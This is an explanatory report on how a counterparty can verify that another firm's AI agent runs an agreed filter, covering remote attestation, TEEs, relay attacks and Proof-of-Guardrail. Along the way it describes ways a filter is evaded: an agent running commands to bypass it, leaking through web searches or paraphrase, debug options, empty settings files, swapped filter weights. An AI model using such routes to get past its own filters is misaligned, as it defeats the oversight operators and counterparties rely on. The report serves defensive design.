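# Proving to a counterparty which constraint layer an AI agent is running

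## What has to be proved, to whom, and when no proof is needed

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts through tools such as email or a web browser, observes the result and tries again. The company or person that runs it is the operator. Many operators add a filter, a second program that checks each message or action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or alters it. Whether the filter runs is mostly the operator's own affair while the agent works only inside the operator's business, but it also matters to outsiders once the agent deals with them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to interact increasingly across organisational boundaries, with counterparties "both known and unknown". They leave aside the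 case in which the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to, which is the subject of this report. In that case, a counterparty has only the operator's word that a certain filter is running, cannot inspect the machine, and knows that the operator may gain by lying.

Suppose a foundry is negotiating the price of metal castings with a manufacturer, whose purchasing agent wants to know what the castings cost to make. With the real figures, the two firms could find savings that haggling would miss, such as a cheaper alloy or a larger batch. The foundry agrees to let the agent read its cost data on the condition that a filter blocks any message passing the data to a third party. During the negotiation, the agent sends 40 messages of about 500 tokens each, or about 20,000 tokens in total (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word). Some messages go to the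 foundry, and others go to a freight company and to rival foundries that the manufacturer has asked for quotes. The foundry most wants to protect its unit cost of $41.70, which takes up six characters somewhere in those 20,000 tokens.

In this example, the buyer is the operator and the supplier is the counterparty. A wrapper runs the agent and passes its inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter. The filter and wrapper together make up the constraint layer. The supplier can have reason to worry even if the buyer means no harm. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving that a filter ran, considers both negligent operators who misconfigure the filter and malicious ones who skip it.

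### Four claims in one

"Our agent runs behind a filter" sounds like a single claim. The supplier needs four things to be true:

1. The filter on the buyer's machine is the one the two firms agreed on.
2. That filter handled a given message, say number 17, before the message left.
3. Every output of the agent passes through the filter, with no other way out. Security engineers call this complete mediation.
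4. The filter blocks what the supplier is afraid of.

The agreed filter can be installed on the machine without ever being applied to message 17. An engineer may have switched it off for an afternoon to fix a bug, or the wrapper may call it for email but not for the chat channel that one of the rival foundries prefers. An inventory of the machine's software would show no problem in either case.

Suppose the filter did handle message 17 and the other 39. The agent also has a web search tool, and it searches for castings with a unit cost of 41.70 to see how the figure compares. The search gives the number to an outside company, though nobody thought of the query as a message. Jin and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which the agent can run its own commands alongside the filter and bypass it. Their remedy is to accept the operator's private agent only as text, such as prompts, and never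 as code. If the buyer's staff can open the cost data themselves, one of them could also disclose them by phone, which no rule about the agent's outputs would prevent. The supplier's condition therefore has to cover where the data go as well as what the agent sends.

Finally, the secret may get out even if every output passes through the right filter. A filter that searches for the string "41.70" will miss "forty-one seventy", and it will also miss a hint to a rival that the incumbent cannot go below 42. A filter built on a language model catches some paraphrases, but how many has to be measured. When Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, an open model that sorts content into safe and unsafe, on a collection of toxic and harmless chats, it caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. Toxic chat differs from cost data, so this result is only a warning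 about leak filters. If a leak filter had an independent 54 per cent chance of catching each message, an agent that tried the leak in three separate messages would get at least one through about 84 per cent of the time.

Jin and colleagues conclude that operators should not advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. The first three claims are about what happened on a computer, and a computer can produce evidence of that. But the supplier has to judge whether the filter is any good, either by reading and testing it or by trusting somebody else's tests. Most users will never do such testing, so Jin and colleagues would have counterparties insist on open-source filters that a community of researchers regards as best practice. That seems workable for toxic language, but it helps less with a confidentiality condition that two firms drew up for one negotiation, because only those firms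 have a reason to test the filter.

### When the supplier can check for itself

Sometimes the supplier needs no proof because it can check the buyer's messages itself. Suppose the buyer also promises that its agent will send no hidden instructions meant to hijack the supplier's sales agent, and that a publicly available filter screens for them. The supplier can download the same filter, run it on each incoming message and discard whatever the filter blocks. The supplier's safety then doesn't depend on whether the buyer ever ran its own copy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general point with a coding agent. A customer may have no way to assess the developer's claims about the agent's reliability, but can run software to check the code it delivers.

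The shortcut needs a filter that is public and whose verdict depends on the message alone. It works best if the filter is also deterministic, meaning that the same message always gets the same verdict. Determinism matters more for assigning blame than for protection. If the filter is a language model whose verdict varies from run to run, the supplier can still refuse any message its own copy blocks, but it can't accuse the buyer of cheating, because the same message may have passed when the buyer ran the filter.

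This method cannot check the condition about the cost data, because that condition covers messages the supplier never sees. If the buyer forwarded copies of everything its agent sent to the freight company and the rival foundries, it would disclose other firms' confidential quotes. The supplier could run the filter on those copies, but it still wouldn't know whether the buyer had left out a message that broke the condition.

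A different difficulty arises when a check depends on private data. For example, a filter might let an offer through only if the buyer's account holds enough money to pay for it. Even if the supplier receiving the offer has all the filter's code, it cannot run the check without the account balance, which the buyer has good reason to keep private.

An operator may want to hide its filter because anyone who can study it can look for ways past it. Jin and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their own system, which requires a public filter. Secrecy helps less when the operator is the party under suspicion. A buyer that wrote the filter can tune its agent to get past it, so secrecy helps against a buyer only if someone else wrote the filter and kept it from the buyer too. Showing the code to a trusted mediator solves part of the problem but creates a risk of bribery. *Cooperative AI via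 Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that will not reveal their parameters and rely on a mediator to vouch for them. The mediator can take a bribe for a false report at no risk, as long as no single party can produce evidence of the cheating.

### A promise the other side can believe

The supplier faces what social scientists call a commitment problem. Both firms do better if the supplier shares its figures and the buyer keeps quiet about them. But once the agent has read them, the buyer gains by using them to push down a rival's quote. The supplier expects this, so it shares nothing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) stresses that cooperation can fail in this way even when all parties are perfectly informed about each other's interests. The parties lack a commitment device, something that either penalizes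 breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. The paper lists reputation, delegation to a trusted authority, contracts and hardware as such devices, and suggests that trusted hardware and cryptography could let people hand quite complex commitments to machines without a central authority.

The familiar safeguards, contracts and certificates, give the supplier little protection. The supplier can enforce a contract against a leak only if it can trace the leak, and a rival that suddenly quotes $41 is unlikely to explain how it arrived at that price. A certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything, and they cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

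*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that it either cannot go back on it or would lose by doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Cooperation depends on the other side having reason to believe this. If a buyer sincerely installs the filter but cannot show that it has, the supplier will behave exactly as if there were no filter. In the paper's own example, which is close to the foundry's, an AI system could be credibly committed to erasing private information that someone reveals to it. No human negotiator can do this, because people cannot forget at will.

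Chan and colleagues point out that commitments built into an agent are limited because a user who dislikes what the agent is about to do can shut it down. Although the agent then delivers nothing, the supplier can accept this because the agent also leaks nothing, provided that no copy of the data stays within the buyer's reach.

Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use", because whoever can make a believable promise can often make a believable threat. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that the technology should favour cooperation, because verification usually takes some work from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help its blackmailer look convincing. The researcher makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well. That exception seems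 large, because a filter is a simple automatic mechanism, and in Jin and colleagues' tests the counterparty's part of the checking took about five milliseconds. Hammond and colleagues' example of ransomware is also a problem for this argument, because a victim deciding whether to pay would want proof that payment brings the files back.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and nonces

The evidence that a buyer can offer rests on a few standard tools from cryptography.

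A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same data always give the same digest. Dang (2012) explains in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, the US federal standard for these functions, that people use digests to detect whether a message has changed since the digest was computed. NIST, which issued the standard, calls a hash function secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. The supplier can therefore keep a digest of the agreed filter and later compare it with the digest of whatever the buyer's machine has loaded. Jin and colleagues altered a line of their filter in ten trials, and the digests did not match in any of them.

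A signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature on a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the statement has been changed. Jin and colleagues altered a random byte of a signed statement 100 times, and their check rejected every altered copy. But a signature only establishes who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the buyer signs the sentence "the filter ran", the supplier learns only that the buyer says so. For the signature to be stronger evidence, the key must belong to something the buyer does not control.

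A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data, so that its owner can reveal the data later but can't swap them for something else in the meantime. It is not a promise about anyone's conduct. A buyer with a secret filter could publish a commitment to the filter's code before the negotiation and, if a dispute arose, show the code to an arbitrator, who could check whether it was the same. A plain hash fixes data but may not hide them. There are only 10,000 prices from one cent to $100, so a laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the match. To hide the $41.70, the supplier would add a long random value before hashing and reveal both together later. Jin and colleagues don't need to hide the conversation from the two parties to it, so their system puts a plain hash of the user's request and the agent's response into the signed statement. When they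 changed the response in 100 trials, the hash never matched.

A nonce is a number, normally random, that is used only once. Without one, the buyer could obtain a genuine signed statement on Monday, remove the filter on Tuesday and send Monday's statement again on Wednesday. If the supplier picks a new random number on Wednesday and requires the signed statement to include it, Monday's statement will fail the check. The supplier then knows that the signer produced the statement after the supplier chose the number, but not what the buyer did to the machine after signing.

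### Three families of evidence

The remaining task is to get assurance about the filter from a source other than the buyer, and there are three broad ways to do it.

The buyer can run the constraint layer in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software, including its operating system. The platform signs a statement containing the hash of the loaded code, using a key that the buyer cannot access. The supplier then has to trust the chip maker or cloud provider, and trust that nobody has broken the chip.

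The buyer can instead supply a cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation was done correctly without revealing anything about its private inputs, so it would suit the filter that looks at the bank balance. It is convincing because it is sound, meaning that the chance of anyone proving a false claim is negligible. The supplier relies on mathematics and a correct implementation rather than on a chip, and the buyer needs computing time to produce the proof. A related method, the Web Proof, shows that a given transcript came from a named web server over an encrypted connection.

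Alternatively, the supplier, or a third party that both firms accept, can run the recorded messages through the filter again and compare the verdicts with those the buyer reported. This requires no special chip or new mathematics, but it does require the records, and it detects a leak only after it has happened.

Sun and colleagues make a related distinction between commitments whose integrity is built in through cryptography and "optimistic" ones, where the parties watch for violations and punish them. They found that systems in use in 2023 tended to take the optimistic approach because the cryptography was complex and slow. They also warned against that approach where a single violation can be very profitable, and cited incidents in which somebody exploited this weakness at a cost of $20 million. The foundry's cost data may present the same problem on a smaller scale. A rival that learns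 the $41.70 figure can use it in every later tender, so a penalty large enough to deter the buyer from leaking it would have to reflect years of lost business, and the supplier would still have to detect the leak to collect the penalty.

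## Remote attestation: showing which code a machine has loaded

A trusted execution environment can produce a signed statement, called an attestation report, for the supplier to check before it hands over its cost data. Remote attestation is the procedure for producing and checking this report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, provides a common vocabulary for the procedure and separates three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verdict. Here the buyer's machine is the attester and the supplier is the relying party. The supplier can also act as the verifier or pay a specialist to do so.

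### From launch to signed report

Suppose the buyer runs the agent, the wrapper and the filter in a confidential virtual machine on a server with an AMD processor. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory so the rest of the server cannot read it.

At launch, the server's ordinary software copies the virtual machine's starting contents into memory one page at a time. A separate security processor on the AMD chip hashes each page and folds the result into a running value. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the value after page *i* is

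hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pageᵢ) ‖ addressᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The value after the last page is the measurement. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so one altered page, or the right pages at the wrong addresses, gives a different measurement. The buyer can choose what to load, but the security processor fixes the measurement before the virtual machine runs its first instruction.

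The supplier then sends a nonce. The wrapper passes it to the security processor, which copies it into a free field of the report, adds the measurement and signs the report with the attestation key. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes a version of this procedure for Cocos AI, a platform where several parties can compute on their combined private data. They stress that the signature also covers the free field.

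The report that reaches the supplier might look like this (the values are invented, and the long ones shortened):

| Field | Value in the report | What the supplier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 9f3c51…e07a | The value it expects for the agreed software |
| Report data (the free field) | 5b20d8…11c4 | The nonce it has just sent |
| Guest policy | Debugging off | Debugging off |
| Firmware versions | Security firmware 23, microcode 219 | At least 22 and 213 |
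| Chip ID | c81d07…94be | The chip named in the certificate |
| Signature | 30a7f2…6d19 | Valid under that chip's public key |

The supplier first checks the signature. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's key, and the supplier can get the root certificate from AMD instead of from the buyer. AMD's design derives the chip's key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot sign as though it had the latest patch. This matters because researchers have repeatedly broken older versions of these systems.

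*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that score grant applications with a language model. In its scheme, the relying party checks the certificate chain, the measurement and the nonce. On AMD hardware the supplier should also check the debugging flag, because with debugging on, whoever controls the server can have the security processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory without changing the measurement.

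### Where the expected measurement comes from

The supplier's table has a measurement beginning 9f3c. A machine with no filter would also have a measurement, equally random-looking and with an equally valid signature. The measurement is informative only when the supplier has a reference value, which is the measurement the agreed software should produce. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, a draft IETF standard, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) advise relying parties not to trust a report merely because its signature leads back to a recognized root, and to make sure that somebody has endorsed the entire software stack.

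If the supplier has the source code, it can compute the reference value itself, but only if the build is reproducible. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because build tools can insert the date or the name of the working directory, and a library that the program depends on may have changed. Any such difference changes the measurement, and the supplier can't tell from the measurement alone whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a disabled filter. A reproducible build fixes the version of every tool and library and strips out dates and paths, so that anyone who follows the build instructions gets an identical file.

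For a confidential virtual machine, the recipe has to cover the virtual firmware, the operating system, the wrapper and the filter. On AMD hardware, the number of virtual processors also affects the resulting hash, because the security processor hashes their starting state. The firmware often comes from the cloud provider, in which case the supplier needs the provider's source code or a hash the provider publishes.

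A matching build shows that the measured image came from this source, but somebody still has to read the source. The filter may be a few thousand lines long, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions, so it makes sense to use an unmodified operating system from a public distribution, check that it matches the published version, and spend the reading time on the wrapper and the filter.

If the buyer wants to keep the filter secret, an auditor can read the source code and build the image from it. The auditor then signs a statement that the image with measurement 9f3c… came from source code it has examined, and describes what the filter does. The supplier now has to trust the auditor, who could be bribed just as a mediator could. The risk is somewhat smaller than with a mediator because the statement covers one exact image. If the source is ever disclosed in a dispute, anyone can rebuild the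 image and detect a false statement about where it came from. A dishonest opinion on the filter's quality is harder to prove.

The IETF drafts don't settle these questions. Sheffer and colleagues mention source code, reproducible builds and formal verification as ways to establish what their protocol cannot, but say that choosing among them is out of scope.

### What each kind of hardware measures

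AMD's design is one of several in commercial use. They differ in how much software the measurement covers and in who could forge a report.

| Hardware | What it measures | Who signs | Whom the counterparty must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | The starting code and data of one protected part of a program | An Intel program on the same machine, with a key certified through Intel | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's starting memory, plus registers for software that starts later | An Intel program on the same machine, with a key certified through Intel | Intel, and the authors of the firmware and operating system |
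| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's starting memory | The chip's security processor, with a key certified by AMD | AMD, and the authors of the firmware and operating system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The whole image of a small isolated virtual machine, with separate hashes for its kernel and its application | Amazon's Nitro hypervisor | Amazon, as both maker and host |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | The GPU's firmware and security settings | The GPU, with a key certified by Nvidia | Nvidia, and the maker of the CPU's TEE |

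An SGX enclave is a protected region inside an ordinary program. It requires the supplier to trust the least software, and a small filter might be nearly all the code that needs reading. The operating system stays outside the enclave, but the enclave depends on it to open files and network connections. An enclave therefore suits a filter better than a whole agent with its tools and a large model.

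TDX and SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, so ordinary agent software runs unchanged. But the launch measurement often covers only the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system. If nothing ties the firmware to the contents of the disk, two customers of the same cloud provider can have identical measurements while one runs the agreed filter and the other runs none. To prevent this, whoever builds the image has to make the firmware accept only a kernel with a specific hash, and the kernel accept only a disk with a specific hash.

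Each boot stage can record the hash of the next stage before starting it, instead of refusing to start unknown software. TDX has four registers for these records. AMD machines commonly keep them in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops. Cocos AI's checking policy therefore lists expected register values for the firmware, bootloader, kernel and initial file system, alongside the fields of AMD's report. The supplier must then also trust the virtual TPM and find out who runs it.

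Amazon designs the isolation for Nitro Enclaves, runs the data centre and signs the attestation report, so it could forge the report. Nitro may still suit the supplier better than a chip in the buyer's own server room. The supplier distrusts the buyer, and a buyer who rents an enclave from Amazon has no physical access to the hardware. An independent company makes the chip in the server room, but the buyer has unlimited physical access to it.

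### Joining the reports of a CPU and a GPU

A large language model normally runs on a GPU, a processor built to do many calculations at once. Even if the filter runs entirely on the CPU, the supplier has reason to care about the GPU, because the agent's model processes the cost data there. The server's owner could copy that data from an ordinary GPU's memory without sending any message that the filter could block.

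Nvidia's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the model, the agent or the filter. It is useful only alongside a CPU report, and the software inside the confidential virtual machine has to connect the two. The GPU's driver, which is part of the measured image, opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU authenticates itself with a key that Nvidia has certified. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, receives its signed report and compares the contents with reference values that Nvidia publishes. It passes the model and the cost data to the GPU only after this check.

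If the supplier has read that software and found its measurement in the CPU's report, it can infer that the GPU passed the check. The supplier can also ask to see the GPU's report and require that the free field of the CPU's report contain a hash of it. Without the hash, the buyer could present a CPU report from one machine and a GPU report from another, while running the agent's model on a different GPU that has no protection.

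*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) surveys ways to combine attestation with encrypted connections. It analyzes only a simple attester with one measured environment, and leaves for later devices made of several attesting parts, such as a server with a confidential CPU and a confidential GPU.

### What the measurement leaves out

Suppose the agreed filter reads its list of forbidden figures from a settings file when it starts, and the buyer supplies an empty file. The code is what the two firms agreed on, so the measurement matches, but the filter lets everything through. If the filter is built on a language model, the buyer could also leave the code alone and load different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that the buyer has tuned to make the filter ignore prices.

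The same gap exists for anything that enters the machine after launch, including prompts, documents and tool outputs. In *AI Identity*, a review of how organizations identify AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that an attacker can inject instructions into an agent's prompt or abuse its tools without touching the underlying model. They write that a credential based on attestation "authenticates the container and not the content". Even with every file fixed, the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a counterparty that knows which files an agent is running still can't be sure what it will do.

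A machine can also load code after it has been measured. If the measured image contains a Python interpreter, and the wrapper fetches a script from the buyer's server and runs it, the measurement identifies the interpreter but not the script. Whoever reads the code for the supplier should look for every place where the wrapper loads a plug-in, accepts a remote command or takes an option that turns the filter off.

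Most of these gaps have a remedy. The buyer can build the weights and settings into the image, so that the measurement covers them. If the files are too large or change too often, the measured code can contain their expected hashes and reject any file that doesn't match. Or it can hash each file as it loads and put the result in a register or in the report's free field, where the supplier will see it. Bicakci's design for grant scoring takes this approach to attest the model and the scoring rubric. He also describes a Microsoft service that publishes a policy naming the approved versions of its model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message).

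The supplier can handle the list of forbidden figures more easily by checking the report first and then sending the list over an encrypted connection that ends inside the measured code. The supplier wrote the list, so it doesn't need a hash of the file, provided the code applies that list and no other. This also keeps the $41.70 out of any image that the buyer's engineers can open.

If the wrapper treats the agent as untrusted, the buyer's prompts can stay private and unmeasured, as they do in Jin and colleagues' system. The supplier then learns nothing about what the agent is trying to do and relies only on the filter.

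The measurement also doesn't cover steps that happen before data reach the TEE. In Bicakci's design, software outside the TEE strips hidden text from the applicant's file, screens it for planted instructions, and logs a hash of the file before and after. An auditor who has the original file and the cleaning program can repeat the step and compare the hashes, but attestation alone would not reveal that the cleaning program had removed a paragraph that helped the applicant.

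### Updates and the moment of signing

The supplier's nonce rules out an old report. A date in the report could not replace the nonce, because the host may control the clock of a confidential virtual machine. But as Sardar notes, attestation provides guarantees about a machine only at the time of signing.

A newly signed report usually contains an old measurement, because the hardware hashed the memory at launch. If an engineer logs in to the running virtual machine and replaces the filter, a report the buyer requests a minute later will contain the same launch measurement as before. Sardar argues that reports made during a connection, and not only at its start, can cover an AI agent's changing weights and context, and calls the result the attester's complete security posture. That seems too strong, because a later report can include such changes only if trusted code inside the machine keeps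 recording them. The supplier should therefore check that the image has no remote login, mounts its disk read-only and cannot update itself in place.

An honest update then requires building a new image and restarting. If the buyer fixes a bug in the filter, the measurement no longer matches, and the supplier's check fails just as it would if the buyer had removed the filter. The supplier therefore needs the new source, or the auditor's new statement, before the buyer switches to the new image. The two firms could agree on three days' notice, but an urgent security fix would then force them to either run the agent with a known vulnerability for those three days or take it offline.

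Some hardware can avoid this problem. An SGX report identifies the key that signed the program, and a Nitro report can do the same for an image, so a counterparty can accept any version from a publisher it trusts. This works well if an independent company publishes the filter. But if the buyer holds the signing key, a supplier that accepts any version signed with it is agreeing in advance to whatever the buyer chooses to install.

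The version numbers change when the chip's own firmware is updated. When the chip maker fixes a flaw, the supplier should raise the minimum version it accepts. A machine that previously passed may then fail, even though the buyer has changed nothing.

For a negotiation that lasts several days, the supplier will want more than one report. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, lets either side ask for new evidence at any time without closing the connection. Asking every few minutes looks feasible, since Sardar cites an informal test in which producing the evidence and setting up the connection took about 0.14 seconds on AMD hardware and one second on Intel TDX.

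A supplier that relies on a specialist verifier must decide how old a verdict it will accept. In what the IETF calls the background-check model, the supplier forwards each report to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the passport model, the buyer gets a signed verdict from the verifier and can reuse it across connections until it expires. If the verdict is valid for a day, the buyer could pass the check in the morning, restart without the filter at noon, and still present a valid verdict.

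### When the report comes from another machine

A nonce does not prevent a simpler trick, which security researchers call a relay attack. Suppose the buyer has two machines. One runs the agreed filter in a confidential virtual machine, and the other is an ordinary server running an agent without the filter. The supplier connects to the ordinary server and sends its nonce. That server forwards the nonce to the protected machine, collects a genuine report and passes it to the supplier. The signature, patch level, measurement and nonce are all correct, so the supplier uploads its cost data to the server without the filter.

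To stop it, the supplier needs evidence that the machine in the report is the one it is connected to. The connection will normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. In the opening handshake, the client picks a secret number *x* and sends gˣ, and the server picks a secret number *y* and sends gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot feasibly compute it. The server also signs the exchange with an identity key, whose public half is in its certificate.

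One remedy is to put the identity key in the report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, a 2018 paper on Intel SGX, embeds the attestation data in the server's certificate, so the TLS software needs no changes. Cocos AI's version creates a new identity key for each connection and fills the report's free 64-byte field with a hash, SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). The buyer's ordinary server can still forward this report, but it can't complete the handshake without the matching private key, which stays inside the protected machine.

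In January 2026 Sardar and two co-authors presented a formal analysis of such schemes to the IETF. They had modelled the schemes in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the implementations tied the report to the shared secret gˣʸ. An attacker who extracted the private key from the TEE could therefore choose its own *y*, complete the handshake and read everything, and the report would still pass every check. The affected systems included Cocos AI and Meta's Private Processing. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the problem.

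Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but reply that the attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation. That reply is reasonable for a customer worried about an outsider on the network, but less reassuring for the supplier, because the party it suspects may have the machine in its own building. Meta's system put only a nonce from the handshake into the attestation report. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which deals with physical attacks on TEEs, classifies schemes that bind only a nonce as weak and those that bind data such as the server's certificate as robust.

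Newer designs tie the report to the individual connection as well. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) does it with the server's half of the key exchange. Its system, TLSLatch, places this value in the evidence:

b = H(server tag, group, gʸ)

Here "group" is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on for the exchange. The supplier computes the same hash from its own handshake. A server in the middle can pass on the protected machine's gʸ, but without *y* it cannot derive the keys. If it sends a gʸ of its own, the hash won't match. Since gʸ is public, TLSLatch needs no secrets from the TLS software, but it must check that the value belongs to a live connection inside the virtual machine before attesting it.

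Sheffer and colleagues likewise bind the report during the handshake, to a hash of the opening messages from both sides together with the server's public key. The *Exported Authenticators* draft waits until the handshake is over. Each side then derives a value from the connection's secrets and from the supplier's request, and the report contains

Hash(public key ‖ derived value)

A server between the supplier and the protected machine has a separate connection to each. The two connections have different secrets, so a report made for one fails on the other. The supplier must withhold its cost data until the check is complete.

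Researchers dispute which of these designs is safe. Sheffer and colleagues claim that theirs resists relays as well as the later binding does, because both sides contribute new random values to the opening messages. In *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list a subsequent version of that design as still vulnerable because its binding contains no shared secret. They report that Cocos AI has moved to attestation after the handshake, and that Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast remain exposed. They also count 20 published entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, though the tally is their own, and Sardar is the first author of the rival draft. Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy co-wrote both designs. Sardar and his co-authors first proposed a repair that would have altered one of TLS's own messages, which the charter of the IETF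 group on attested connections forbids. Neither draft is a standard yet.

For the supplier, it probably matters more that both bindings can fail if a server in the middle can choose the contents of the free field that the protected machine signs. That server is one end of the supplier's connection, so it can compute both the hash of the opening messages and the derived value. Sheffer and colleagues describe this danger for machines that run the TLS software outside the TEE, where a compromised host can use the TEE as a signing service. They say the TEE must check the value against the key it holds. The *Exported Authenticators* draft requires that only signed code can request a report, and that the measurement covers the TLS software.

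In a confidential virtual machine, the report covers the whole machine, so an AI agent that can run commands there with administrator rights may be able to request a report with any content it chooses. The supplier's reader therefore has to confirm that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured code and that only the wrapper can request reports.

A properly bound report doesn't identify the machine's owner. In what *TEE Anchor* calls a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to a different genuine machine that they can open up and probe. Sheffer and colleagues recommend combining attestation with an ordinary certificate, which identifies the owner. A certificate in the buyer's name won't reassure a supplier that suspects the buyer, so *TEE Anchor* proposes that the attestation evidence also guarantee which organization the machine belongs to. The supplier could then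 insist on a data centre that the buyer's staff cannot enter.

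## Showing that the filter handled a given message

The supplier learns from a properly bound attestation report which software is running at the other end of its connection, but learns nothing about message 17. For a report to cover a particular message, the wrapper has to put a hash of that message in the report's free field. The supplier also has to confirm from the wrapper's source code that the wrapper does this only for messages that have passed the filter.

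### A report for each response

Jin and colleagues built their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, on this idea. They treat everything public as one program, *f*, which contains the wrapper, the filter and the filter's settings. The operator's private agent is an input to *f* and not a part of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator loads *f* into a TEE, and the hardware records the measurement *m*.
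2. The operator loads the private agent. The hardware has already taken the measurement, so *m* is the same whatever the agent contains.
3. A user sends a request *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and obtains a signed report containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the public source code, and recomputes *d* from the request and the response.

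The user has to infer that the filter ran, because no field in the report records it. The inference relies on *m* to identify the program, *d* to show that this response reached step 4 of it, and the source code to show that every route to step 4 passes through the filter. If the code has a way around the filter, such as a debugging option, the user will get an equally valid report for an unfiltered response. The supplier's assurance about message 17 therefore depends on how well it has read the wrapper's code.

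Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. They packed a small Linux system, the agent software and the filter into an image for AWS Nitro Enclaves. When the enclave starts, a script isolates the network and launches a local server, which is the only language model service OpenClaw can use. The server relays requests to the real model and filters both its inputs and its outputs. Another local server requests the attestation reports.

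The wrapper can also add text to the operator's private prompt. Jin and colleagues' project page gives the example of a financial assistant whose wrapper inserts an instruction to provide balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser. The foundry could likewise ask for an instruction never to disclose unit costs. But the buyer's own prompt could contradict that instruction, so the foundry would still depend on the filter.

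The version that Jin and colleagues put on Telegram departs from the five steps by hashing only the response, so the user can't prove which question the response answered. An attested "Yes, we accept" could be a reply to an offer of $45 or of $40. The omission also removes the easiest protection against replay, which is for the supplier to include a nonce in its request. The supplier would instead have to get the agent to repeat the nonce in its reply.

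In the Telegram version, the agent decides when to request a report, though a user can also request one in the chat. The supplier should therefore reject any message that arrives without a report. The project page has instructions for comparing the register that covers the application code. A careful supplier would also compare the register that covers the whole image, because a buyer could alter the operating system without changing the application.

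### What the reports cost in time and money

Jin and colleagues measured the filter Llama Guard 3 on the collection of toxic and harmless chats. They also measured Loki, a filter that extracts factual claims from a response and searches the web for evidence.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | +29.7% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | +38.0% |
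| Loki check | 20.41 s | 15.96 s | +27.8% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | +24.8% |

Jin and colleagues put the average overhead at 34 per cent, which matches the two Llama Guard rows, but the average of all four rows is 30 per cent. The times varied a lot between responses (the 2.83 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.66), so these percentages are rough. They attribute the delay to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic.

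Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. With Llama Guard, the enclave and the report together add about one second per message, or 40 seconds over the buyer's 40 messages. The choice of filter affects the delay far more, since Loki needs 16 seconds per response even on an ordinary machine.

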